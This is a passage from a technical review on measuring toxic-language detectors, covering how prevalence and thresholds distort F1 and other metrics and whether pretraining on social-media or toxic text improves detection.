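| Jigsaw Wikipedia comments | 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| OLID | 33% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Implicit Hate | 40% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| ToxiGen | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| HateXplain (hateful or offensive) | 59% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

Llama-3's F1 of 0.58 on OLID is only about 8 points higher than the F1 from flagging every text. Its F1 on Jigsaw is lower, at 0.44, but is about 25 points above the same baseline.

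*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that random guessing scores at most 0.5 in macro-F1 on average. It reaches 0.5 when the share of texts it flags equals the share that are toxic. A macro-F1 of 0.55 is therefore close to random guessing, while a toxic-class F1 of 0.55 can be quite good on a dataset where 8% of texts are toxic.

### Micro, macro and weighted F1

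Papers often report "F1" without saying which kind. The differences are large for the detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1:

| Score | 50% toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| F1, toxic class | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Micro-F1 (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
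| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Micro-F1 pools the counts for all classes before calculating F1. When each text has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Weighted F1 calculates F1 for each class and averages the results, weighted by class size. Both scores rise as toxic texts become rarer, even though nearly all the texts the detector flags are then clean.

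Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, found that most early studies reported micro-averages, which can hide poor performance on a single class. In one study, the F1 for sexist tweets was 47 points below the overall figure.

Macro-F1 gives the two classes equal weight, so it reveals poor performance on the toxic class, but it still depends on prevalence. It also has two definitions. The usual one averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the detector above at 1% prevalence, the second definition gives 0.66 instead of 0.54. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the choice of definition can change which classifier ranks first, and recommends the usual one. Opitz checked 42 papers describing shared language-processing tasks and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula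 for their metric.

With three or more classes, macro-F1 can hide a weak class too. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tested the commercial model Sol, which had a macro-F1 of 0.776 on HateXplain. When Sol had to separate hate speech, offensive language and normal text, its F1 for the offensive class was only 0.448, because it labelled 42% of offensive posts as hate.

### What a fixed threshold does after a shift

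A detector might give three toxic comments scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three clean ones scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. If unfamiliar slang on a new platform halved every score, the toxic comments would still rank above the clean ones, but the highest score would be 0.45, so the detector would flag nothing and F1 would fall from 1 to 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would bring F1 back to 1.

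AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a detector ranks texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, and in this example it stays at 1. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) found a similar pattern in detectors of facial movements, whose F1 generally changed much more than their AUROC when they were tested on a new dataset.

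Scores can also shift because the detector changes. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without assigning version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that the average toxicity score of one collection of texts fell by 34% when Perspective rescored it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts in that collection changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

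A bad threshold, a worse ranking or a change in prevalence can each lower an F1 score, and the score doesn't show which one did. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news detectors on unfamiliar topics, where the share of positive texts fell from 46% to 12%. One detector's precision dropped from 0.99 to 0.70 while its recall stayed at 0.95 or above. Most of the drop came from the false-positive rate, which rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%. If recall and the false-positive rate had not changed, precision would still have been about 0.96 at the lower prevalence. The paper attributes the drop to a threshold that no longer suited the lower prevalence. The threshold was probably not the only problem, because average precision, which measures ranking, also fell, although AUROC, another ranking measure, remained high.

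Trying every threshold can show whether a badly chosen one explains a low F1. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility was at most 0.33 at every threshold. The choice of threshold can't explain that result, though low prevalence or a different label definition might.

Comparisons are also unfair if only one model has a tuned threshold. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a diabetes classifier appeared to beat its baseline by 0.089 in F1, but tuning the baseline's threshold on the source data removed the advantage. Tuning it on the test labels would be cheating, since nobody has those labels when a detector goes into use.

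Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that the threshold that maximises F1 drifts towards 0 or 1 as events become very rare. A threshold tuned on a balanced dataset is therefore a poor default for a live platform, where toxic text is usually rarer.

### What other metrics add

AUROC is the natural metric to report alongside F1 when comparing datasets, because it doesn't depend on prevalence or on a threshold. But it can be high even when the detector is nearly unusable. If the scores of toxic and clean texts follow bell curves of equal width, the detector with *R* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.93, even at 1% prevalence, where more than nine in ten of the texts it flags are clean. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out that two sets of scores can also have the same AUROC but need very different thresholds.

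A precision-recall curve shows the precision at each level of recall, and average precision is the area under it. Both focus on the toxic class but depend on prevalence, since random guessing has an average precision equal to the prevalence, π. Tonneau and colleagues report average precisions of 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Random guessing would score about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on the tweets, so the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% greatly exaggerates the loss of skill.

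Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators would still have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones.

Moderators who can't tolerate many false alarms need to know a detector's recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. This leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold, and at a 1% false-positive rate the model keeps only about a tenth of its recall.

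This metric's weakness is that its threshold is an estimate. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), thresholds meant to give a 5% false-positive rate gave rates between 2.4% and 8.6% over 20 random splits of the data.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between labels and verdicts. It uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and random guessing scores about 0 at any prevalence. But it still depends on prevalence, falling from 0.70 to 0.23 in the table above. Opitz also shows that an extra mistake can raise it. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and 1 − *F*, is the only score in that table that stays constant, so it doesn't reflect the collapse in precision.

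A detector is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are toxic. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that even the better guard models had an average gap of over 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and that the gap varied a lot between datasets.

Calibration can also become inaccurate when prevalence changes. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity on that dataset, it would mean 31% on a platform where 10% of comments are toxic, and 4% where 1% are. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can be useless, for example if it gives every text a score equal to the prevalence.

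### The case for F1

F1 is useful because it excludes the clean texts that a detector correctly does not flag, which dominate accuracy when toxicity is rare. *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020) added machine-generated examples to the training data and tested detectors across datasets. Average accuracy rose by only 7% in relative terms, while recall rose by 183% and F1 by 180%.

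F1's dependence on prevalence is an advantage when the test set resembles the platform where the detector will run. Moderators on a site with little toxicity see more false alarms for each toxic post they catch, and F1 reflects this, unlike AUROC and balanced accuracy.

The detector with the higher F1 at one prevalence may have the lower F1 at another. When half the texts are toxic, a detector with recall *R* = 0.95 and false-positive rate *F* = 0.30 has an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for one with *R* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.05. When 10% are toxic, the first detector's F1 is 0.41 and the second's is 0.65. F1 is therefore good for choosing a detector for a known setting, but it poorly measures how much performance a detector loses when the setting changes.

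### What any average hides

All these metrics average over texts that may be very different from each other. Identity groups are the best-studied case. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by Borkan and colleagues, introduces three versions of AUROC for texts that mention a particular group:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and clean texts that both mention the group. A low value means the detector can't tell them apart.
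- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares clean texts that mention the group with toxic texts that don't. A low value means that harmless mentions of the group tend to get high scores.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic texts that mention the group with clean texts that don't. A low value means that the detector tends to miss abuse involving the group.

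Suppose a detector adds 0.3 to the score of every comment that mentions Muslims. Subgroup AUC doesn't change, because the order within those comments is the same. But BPSN AUC falls, since harmless comments that mention Muslims now outrank some real abuse.

Mathew and colleagues average each metric across ten groups with a power mean, which can give extra weight to the worst results. If nine groups have an AUC of 0.9 and one has 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.86 and the power mean with an exponent of −5 is 0.73.

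The random seed used in training can affect a detector's performance gap between groups more than its overall score. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the same models with different seeds. They compared recall and false-positive rate between texts that mention religion and texts that don't, and recorded the larger of the two differences. For DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, this difference ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across seeds, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Results from one seed could therefore make the same model look fairly even-handed or badly biased.

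An average can also hide lower recall on implicit abuse, which avoids slurs and open insults. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results for OLID, Qwen-2.5 caught 87% of explicitly offensive tweets but only 59% of implicit ones. About a third of the offensive tweets are implicit, so overall recall was 77%. With the mix in Implicit Hate, where 87% of the hateful texts are implicit, the same two rates would give a recall of 63%. So although recall doesn't depend on the prevalence of abuse in a dataset, it can change with the kind of abuse.

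This probably also explains why Llama-3's recall changed by up to three points on the balanced samples, even though removing clean sentences can't affect recall. Its recall on those samples is almost exactly the average of its recall on explicit and implicit abuse, which suggests that they contained equal numbers of each.

F1 also gives a missed toxic text and a false alarm the same weight. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic. One detector misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 90 other comments, while another misses 50 and wrongly flags 19. Both have an F1 of 0.59. A service that screens for threats would probably prefer the first, and a site that bans users automatically should prefer the second.

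The F-beta score allows for such preferences:

F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

The Fβ score gives more weight to recall when β is above 1 and to precision when β is below 1. With β = 2, the first detector scores 0.70 and the second 0.53, but with β = 0.5 the first scores 0.51 and the second 0.66.

Some researchers choose a threshold that suits their purpose. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) favoured precision over recall. Of the Perspective scores and thresholds it tested, only the severe-toxicity score with a threshold of 0.9 reached a precision of 0.75.

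### A minimal set of numbers to report

Prevalence, recall and the false-positive rate are the most useful numbers to publish, because readers can calculate precision, accuracy and every version of F1 from them, at any prevalence they like. A minimal report on a detector would contain:

- the number of toxic and clean texts in each test set;
- recall and the false-positive rate at a threshold chosen before testing, and how the researchers chose it;
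- F1 for the toxic class, next to the score for flagging everything;
- AUROC, and recall at a false-positive rate of 1% if there are enough clean texts to estimate it;
- recall and the false-positive rate for texts that mention each identity group, and recall for explicit and implicit abuse;
- the average and range of these results over several random seeds, for any detector that the researchers trained themselves.

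## Do models pretrained on social media or abusive text make better detectors?

Models pretrained on social media or abusive text sometimes make better detectors, but usually by only a point or two of macro-F1. Pretraining on ordinary posts from the right kind of platform seems to help about as much as pretraining on hateful ones, and the benefit shrinks as the labelled training set grows. Most of the evidence comes from encoders released between 2018 and 2021, which researchers still use. *PersonaHate* (2026), for instance, compares its detectors with a Twitter version of RoBERTa and with large commercial models.

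### Why the pretraining text might matter

Tweets are short and full of abbreviations, typing errors, hashtags and loose grammar (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020, *BERTweet*). BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia articles, which mostly lack these features and presumably contain few slurs, so its vectors for such language may be poor.

Vocabulary is a separate issue, because developers fix a model's list of tokens before pretraining starts. BERTweet has its own vocabulary, built from tweets, so common slang is more likely to get its own token. HateBERT and fBERT keep BERT's vocabulary, so if BERT splits a slur into three pieces, they do too, and only the vectors for those pieces change.

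| Model | Starting point | Unlabelled text | Amount | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | from scratch | books, English Wikipedia | 3.3 billion words | 30,000 |
| RoBERTa | from scratch | books, Wikipedia, news, stories, web pages | 160 GB | its own |
| BERTweet | from scratch | 850 million English tweets | 16 billion words, 80 GB | 64,000, from tweets |
| HateBERT | BERT | 1.48 million posts from banned Reddit communities | 43 million tokens | BERT's |
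| fBERT | BERT | 1.45 million offensive tweets | not stated in words | BERT's |

BERTweet has BERT's architecture and follows RoBERTa's training procedure. Although it was pretrained on half as much text as RoBERTa, it beat the RoBERTa model of similar size by 3.6 F1 points at detecting irony in tweets and by 1.6 points of average recall at classifying their sentiment. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on toxic language.

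### How continued pretraining works

In continued pretraining, the model goes back to predicting hidden tokens, this time in the new text. Sarkar, Zampieri and colleagues (2021), in *fBERT*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose 15% of the tokens at random. Replace most of them (80%) with a blank, swap 10% for random tokens, and leave the other 10% alone.
2. For each chosen position, have the model give a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
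3. Calculate the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the token that was really there, and adjust the weights to lower it.

HateBERT's developers checked the effect by having HateBERT and BERT complete the sentence "Women are …". HateBERT's top completion was an insult, with a probability of 0.188. BERT's top three were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included". The third had a probability of 0.027, so the insult's probability under BERT was no higher than that. If the insult had been the correct word, the loss would have been 1.7 for HateBERT and at least 3.6 for BERT.

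In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of pretraining text matters. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews, then fine-tuned it on two tasks from each domain. Further pretraining on text from the task's own domain improved seven of the eight scores and left the other unchanged, while text from a mismatched domain lowered five.

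None of these tasks involved toxicity, but the sizes of the gains may indicate how much pretraining on social media would help. The largest gain, from 63.0 to 75.4, was in classifying citations in computer science papers, whose vocabulary differs greatly from that of RoBERTa's original pretraining text. On the two review tasks, the gains were 1.4 and 0.4 points. RoBERTa had already seen a lot of informal web text, and social media is probably closer to reviews than to computer science papers.

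### The original results for HateBERT and fBERT

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *HateBERT*, collected posts from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They trained BERT on these posts for 100 passes, which took 18 days on one graphics processor. Only 17% of the posts contain a word from their list of offensive terms, so HateBERT also learned from a great deal of ordinary Reddit conversation.

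They fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT on three sets of tweets: OLID, AbusEval and HatEval. AbusEval has the same tweets as OLID but narrower labels, which exclude untargeted swearing. HatEval covers hate speech against migrants and women, and counts all other abuse as non-hateful. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
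| OLID | OLID | 80.3 | 80.9 | +0.6 |
| AbusEval | AbusEval | 72.7 | 76.5 | +3.8 |
| HatEval | HatEval | 48.0 | 51.6 | +3.6 |
| OLID | AbusEval | 72.6 | 75.0 | +2.4 |
| OLID | HatEval | 54.5 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| AbusEval | OLID | 71.0 | 71.3 | +0.3 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 61.1 | 62.4 | +1.3 |
| HatEval | OLID | 57.2 | 54.3 | −2.9 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 59.0 | 55.5 | −3.5 |

HateBERT scores higher in all three in-domain comparisons, but only the AbusEval result is convincing. The gain on OLID is no larger than the variation between random seeds. On HatEval, both models score close to 50, which random guessing can reach, and both score higher on it after training on AbusEval than after training on HatEval itself.

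Caselli and colleagues conclude that HateBERT also transfers better to other datasets, especially from a broad label definition to a narrower one. It beats BERT in four of the six transfers, but its average score is slightly lower (62.2 against 62.6). Two of the transfers use the same tweets with different labels. In the four that use different tweets, BERT leads by 1.2 points on average. Each transfer score comes from a single fine-tuned model. In the later GenOffense benchmark, neither HateBERT nor fBERT beat BERT on average.

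fBERT's results look stronger. Sarkar and colleagues took their tweets from SOLID, a collection of over 9 million that other models had scored for offensiveness, and kept those with a score above 0.5.

| Test set (macro-F1) | BERT | HateBERT | fBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 48.3 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| OLID | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| HSOL, three classes | 80.6 | 84.6 | 87.8 |

All three test sets consist of tweets, as does fBERT's pretraining text, while HateBERT was pretrained on Reddit text. fBERT's lead could come from the platform, the offensiveness of the text, or both. Sarkar and colleagues had no version pretrained on inoffensive tweets, but they did try stricter cut-offs for offensiveness. Keeping only the 348,038 tweets with scores above 0.8 lowered macro-F1 by 1.2 to 4.2 points, which could be because the set was smaller or because it excluded milder abuse.

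### Hateful tweets against ordinary tweets

Gokhale, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Love Not Hate*, ran the missing control in Hindi and Marathi, comparing hateful pretraining text with other text from the same source. They gathered about 40 million tweets in each language and ranked them by hatefulness with an existing detector. From each collection they took the million most hateful tweets, the million least hateful and a random million. They then continued pretraining a BERT model for that language separately on each set and on all 40 million tweets. The macro-F1 scores are averages over five fine-tuning runs.

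| Extra pretraining text | MahaHate, 2 classes | MahaHate, 4 classes | HASOC Marathi | HASOC Hindi | CONSTRAINT Hindi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 75.7 |
| 1 million most hateful | 89.5 | 78.5 | 87.5 | 74.0 | 45.2 | 74.9 |
| 1 million random | 89.5 | 79.2 | 86.7 | 75.4 | 46.1 | 75.4 |
| 1 million least hateful | 89.6 | 78.9 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 48.8 | 75.7 |
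| All 40 million | 89.9 | 79.7 | 87.6 | 77.2 | 50.8 | 77.1 |

Models pretrained on the least hateful tweets did better than those pretrained on the most hateful ones on four of the five datasets. The least hateful tweets are also a better control than the random sample, which contains many hateful tweets. Gokhale and colleagues labelled 2,000 random tweets per language by hand and found that 40% of the Hindi tweets and 37% of the Marathi ones were hateful.

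Compared with models that had no extra pretraining, pretraining on a million tweets of any kind lowered the score in 13 of 15 cases. Only the full 40 million tweets helped on every dataset, and the gain was under 0.2 points on the two MahaHate tests. Gokhale and colleagues still describe hateful pretraining as helpful on its own because it beat MuRIL, a multilingual model, but MuRIL isn't the model they started from.

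This is good evidence against the claim that a model must be pretrained on hateful text to detect hate. It is weaker evidence against HateBERT, because Gokhale and colleagues made only two training passes over their tweets, while HateBERT's developers made 100 over their posts. The starting models had also presumably been trained on some hateful text, which only pretraining from scratch on filtered text could rule out.

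### BERTweet, HateBERT and a richer classification head

Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, tested several encoders on seven English datasets with three classification heads. A classification head is the set of layers that turns an encoder's summary vector into a prediction. The simple head is a single layer of weights, and the complex one adds a layer of 512 units before it. The researchers conclude that BERT with a complex head can match HateBERT, and that BERTweet does better than HateBERT.

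Both conclusions depend heavily on the set-up. In one experiment they froze the encoder and trained only the head, and in another they also trained one of the encoder's twelve layers. The table gives macro-F1 on five of the datasets. Founta is a large set of tweets, and Dynabench, from *Learning from the Worst*, contains text that people wrote to fool detectors. The frozen results are averages over three seeds, while the others are the best of 36 runs (three seeds for each of the twelve layers).

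| Dataset | BERT, frozen | BERTweet, frozen | HateBERT, frozen | BERT, one layer | BERTweet, one layer | HateBERT, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 78.7 | 78.6 | 83.7 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Founta | 89.2 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| OLID | 69.0 | 60.7 | 72.7 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| HateXplain | 68.4 | 65.2 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Dynabench | 67.3 | 55.6 | 70.0 | 75.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 |

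In the table, all the frozen models have the complex head, and HateBERT outperforms BERT on four of the five datasets. BERT catches up only when it has the complex head and HateBERT has the simple one, and it then outperforms HateBERT on only four of the seven datasets.

BERTweet scores lower than HateBERT on all seven datasets when the encoder is frozen, but higher on six of them, by 0.2 to 1.3 points, when one layer is trained. A likely reason is that BERT's original training included a second task, judging whether two passages belong together, which used the marker token's vector as a summary. BERTweet's training did not include this task, so its summary vector may be of little use until fine-tuning adjusts it. Developers normally train the whole encoder, so the one-layer results are more relevant to practice. BERTweet's lead in those results is real but small, and most of the datasets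 are tweets or similarly short texts.

A more elaborate classification head also seems to help only when the encoder is frozen. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Using Pre-trained Language Models for Toxic Comment Classification*, trained all the weights of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM, a model pretrained on several languages. On all four of their datasets, a single linear layer had a higher macro-F1 than either of two more elaborate heads.

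When Masud and colleagues trained several layers at once, nearly every ToxiGen run failed, with a macro-F1 of 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label. This is probably because their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 20 times Zhao and colleagues'.

### The benefit shrinks as labelled data grows

Zhao and colleagues continued pretraining on the text of each training set, without its labels, instead of collecting new text. They tried six settings, from 1 to 100 passes over the text. On a set of about 15,000 Facebook comments, the best setting raised macro-F1 by 1.7 points for BERT and 6.1 for RoBERTa. On nearly 160,000 Wikipedia comments, 11 of the 12 BERT and RoBERTa variants did worse than the original models.

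Their most striking result is probably an artefact of macro-F1. On a set of tweets with the classes racist, sexist, both and neither, BERT's macro-F1 rose from 62.0 to 81.9, while its micro-F1 fell slightly, from 87.4 to 87.3. Hardly any tweets are in the "both" class, but it counts for a quarter of the macro-F1. If the F1 for that class rose from 0 to 80, that alone would add 20 points to the macro-F1.

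Zhao and colleagues' comparison of the unmodified models does not clearly show which general corpora are better for pretraining either. RoBERTa had a higher macro-F1 than BERT on two datasets and a lower one on the other two.

The closest recent comparison is *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, by Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), the last two of whom also helped develop HateBERT. The three continued BERT's pretraining on 1.5 million English texts from forums and similar web pages, without selecting for hate. Language models labelled over 97% of a sample from the multilingual collection as neutral.

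Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the forum-trained BERT, BERT and HateBERT on seven English datasets together. With each dataset weighted equally, their average macro-F1 scores were 79.0, 77.5 and 76.9. The paper's own averages, which seem to pool all the test texts, are closer together, at 86.9, 86.6 and 86.1. HateBERT did worse than BERT on five of the seven datasets. On AbusEval, it led BERT by 0.1 points, compared with 3.8 in 2021.

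They also trained a multilingual version and tested it on 16 datasets in four languages. With seven labelled training sets, the forum text raised the average score by 1.5 points, from 71.6 to 73.1. With all sixteen, the gain was only 0.6 points. Extra labelled data helped more than the unlabelled forum text. Adding 46,000 texts labelled by the language model Qwen2.5-14B to the seven training sets raised plain BERT to 75.2. Qwen2.5-14B itself, which has over 100 times as many parameters as BERT, reached 76.1 after fine-tuning on the original seven sets.

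With enough labelled data, pretraining as a whole adds little to a detector's in-domain score. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) compared 38 models. On a combined set of 48,049 posts, RoBERTa scored highest, with an F1 of 92.6. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees that used only weighted word counts and had no pretraining, reached 89.6. Any gain from choosing a better pretraining corpus has to fit within that gap of about three points.

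Neither of these recent comparisons includes a newer encoder such as ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT. Newer encoders may already have been pretrained on more social-media text and so gain even less from extra, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### Differences besides the corpus

BERTweet differs from BERT in vocabulary, training recipe and size as well as pretraining text, so a win for BERTweet can't be credited to tweets alone. A different paper also called *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which builds a new detector on BERTweet, lists BERTweet at 136 million parameters, against BERT's 110 million. The larger vocabulary accounts for the difference, because 34,000 extra tokens with 768 numbers each add about 26 million parameters.

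HateBERT has the same architecture and vocabulary as BERT, but it was trained on about 4.3 billion more tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. Dang and colleagues' forum model partly controls for this extra training because it also started from BERT and used a similar number of texts, though those texts contained nearly three times as many tokens as HateBERT's.

The random seed used in pretraining also affects scores. Masud and colleagues took five BERT models that differed only in that seed, froze them, and trained the same head on each. On OLID, the best of the five beat the worst by 4.6 to 8.4 points, depending on the head's seed. In the frozen comparison above, HateBERT beat BERT on OLID by 3.7 points. Researchers almost never pretrain a specialised model more than once, so a lead of that size between two separately pretrained models could easily be luck.

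Masud and colleagues also tested whether newer pretraining text helps, by comparing the 2019 RoBERTa with versions that other developers had pretrained on web pages and Wikipedia up to October and December 2022. They conclude that it doesn't, although scores rose sharply on three of the seven datasets. The largest rise, about 25 points, was on Founta, whose tweets date from 2017. Knowledge of later events can't explain that rise, and Masud and colleagues suspect that the newer models had already seen the dataset during pretraining. Most of the other datasets are also older than the 2022 models, so recent knowledge was unlikely to help on them.

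## What happens when the same model is pretrained on more or less toxic text?

Removing toxic text from a model's pretraining corpus generally makes the model slightly worse at detecting toxic language, and adding toxic text seems to make it slightly better. In most of the controlled experiments, the change is at most one or two points. Only very heavy filtering has clearly reduced performance by more than that, and mostly on one dataset.

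In these experiments, researchers pretrain the same architecture from scratch on several versions of a corpus, so they can show whether the text itself causes a difference, which a comparison of BERT with HateBERT cannot. The extra pretraining runs are expensive, so there are few such studies and most of the models are small by current standards.

### Filtering two large corpora

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used two corpora: C4, which consists of web pages from a 2019 crawl, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, code, court filings and web pages. The toxicity experiments had three steps:

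1. Score each document with Perspective and remove those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. An alternative filter removes every document that contains a word from a list of obscenities. For C4 there is also an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents, those with a score below 0.06.
2. Pretrain a model on each version of the corpus, with the same settings every time (about 185 billion tokens, counting repeats).
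3. Fine-tune each model separately on three labelled datasets, for 10,000 steps each, and test it on held-out texts from the same dataset.

The labelled datasets were ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames (posts labelled for offensiveness) and DynaHate, the multi-round adversarial collection from *Learning from the Worst*. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100 for the C4 models, with an unweighted average of the four tests.

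| Documents removed from C4 | Data left | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 88.9 |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 88.1 |
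| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 87.3 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 84.3 |
| Contains a listed word | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 87.3 |

AUROC on ToxiGen stays between 90.2 and 91.4 across all eight models, even when the filter removes nearly 40% of the corpus. On the last round of DynaHate, the same filter lowers the score by 8.6 points. One likely reason for ToxiGen's stability is that its statements contain almost no slurs or swearing, so a filter that mainly catches crude language leaves similar statements in the corpus. ToxiGen also has a lot of labelled data, which may make up for what a model missed in pretraining.

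A small difference in AUROC can correspond to a larger difference in recall. If the scores of toxic and clean texts follow bell curves of equal width, the unfiltered model's average AUROC of 88.9 corresponds to a recall of 67% at a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with 70% for the inverse filter and 56% for the strictest filter.

On the Pile, the strictest filter removes about the same share of the data as on C4, but performance drops only half as much. Average AUROC falls from 88.6 to 86.2, and the score on the last round of DynaHate falls by only 2.8 points. The filtered Pile probably still contained more toxic language than the filtered C4, since the model trained on it produced toxic text more often. The larger drop on C4 could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

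### How much of this is noise?

Longpre and colleagues seem to have trained each version only once, so there is no direct measure of chance variation. But they report the unfiltered C4 model twice, as the baseline for the toxicity filters and again for the quality filters, and its scores differ. It scores 91.2 in one place and 93.1 in the other on Social Bias Frames, and 89.0 and 87.4 on round 3 of DynaHate.

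Across the four tests, the typical difference between the two baselines is 1.3 points. If the errors on the four tests are independent, two models' averages over all four could differ by about 1.3 points by chance. This is a rough estimate from a single pair of results, but it makes the inverse filter's gain of 1.2 points doubtful. On Social Bias Frames, the inverse-filtered model beats one baseline by 2.0 points and the other by 0.1. The strictest filter's loss of 4.6 points is much larger than the 1.3 points that chance could explain.

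The direction of the effect is better supported than most of the individual numbers, because average AUROC falls at every stricter threshold on both corpora.

Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter to anyone building a model for toxic domains. Besides noise, another reason for caution is that the filter hardly changes how much of the corpus is toxic. Documents with a score above 0.5 make up 24.2% of C4, and 26.2% after the filter removes the least toxic documents. The filter also improved the model's question answering by 1.7% in relative terms, compared with 1.4% for detection. The detection gain may therefore come from removing some useless text and have little to do with the higher share of toxic text.

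### Less toxic text, or just less text?

A toxicity filter also shrinks the corpus, which could lower performance by itself. In the Pile experiments, removing documents with a toxicity score above 0.5 cuts the data by 19.3% and lowers average AUROC by 1.4 points, whereas removing all code and mathematics cuts the data by 19.1% and raises average AUROC by 0.2 points. The quantity of data therefore doesn't explain the loss, although the comparison is imperfect because code is very different from ordinary prose.

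A better control would remove the same amount of non-toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this with small models trained on a small corpus, where 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their general performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. The study measured bias, though, and nobody seems to have applied its control to toxicity detection.

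The loss from moderate filtering may not be specific to toxicity detection. On C4, filtering at the 0.5 threshold lowered question-answering scores by 2.0% and detection scores by 1.8%. Detection fell clearly more than question answering only at the 0.3 threshold, by 5.2% against 2.7%.

### Removing whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile. The table shows how much each removal changed average AUROC (in points) and their combined score for toxic generation (in percent).

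| Source removed | Share of the data | Change in detection | Change in toxic generation |
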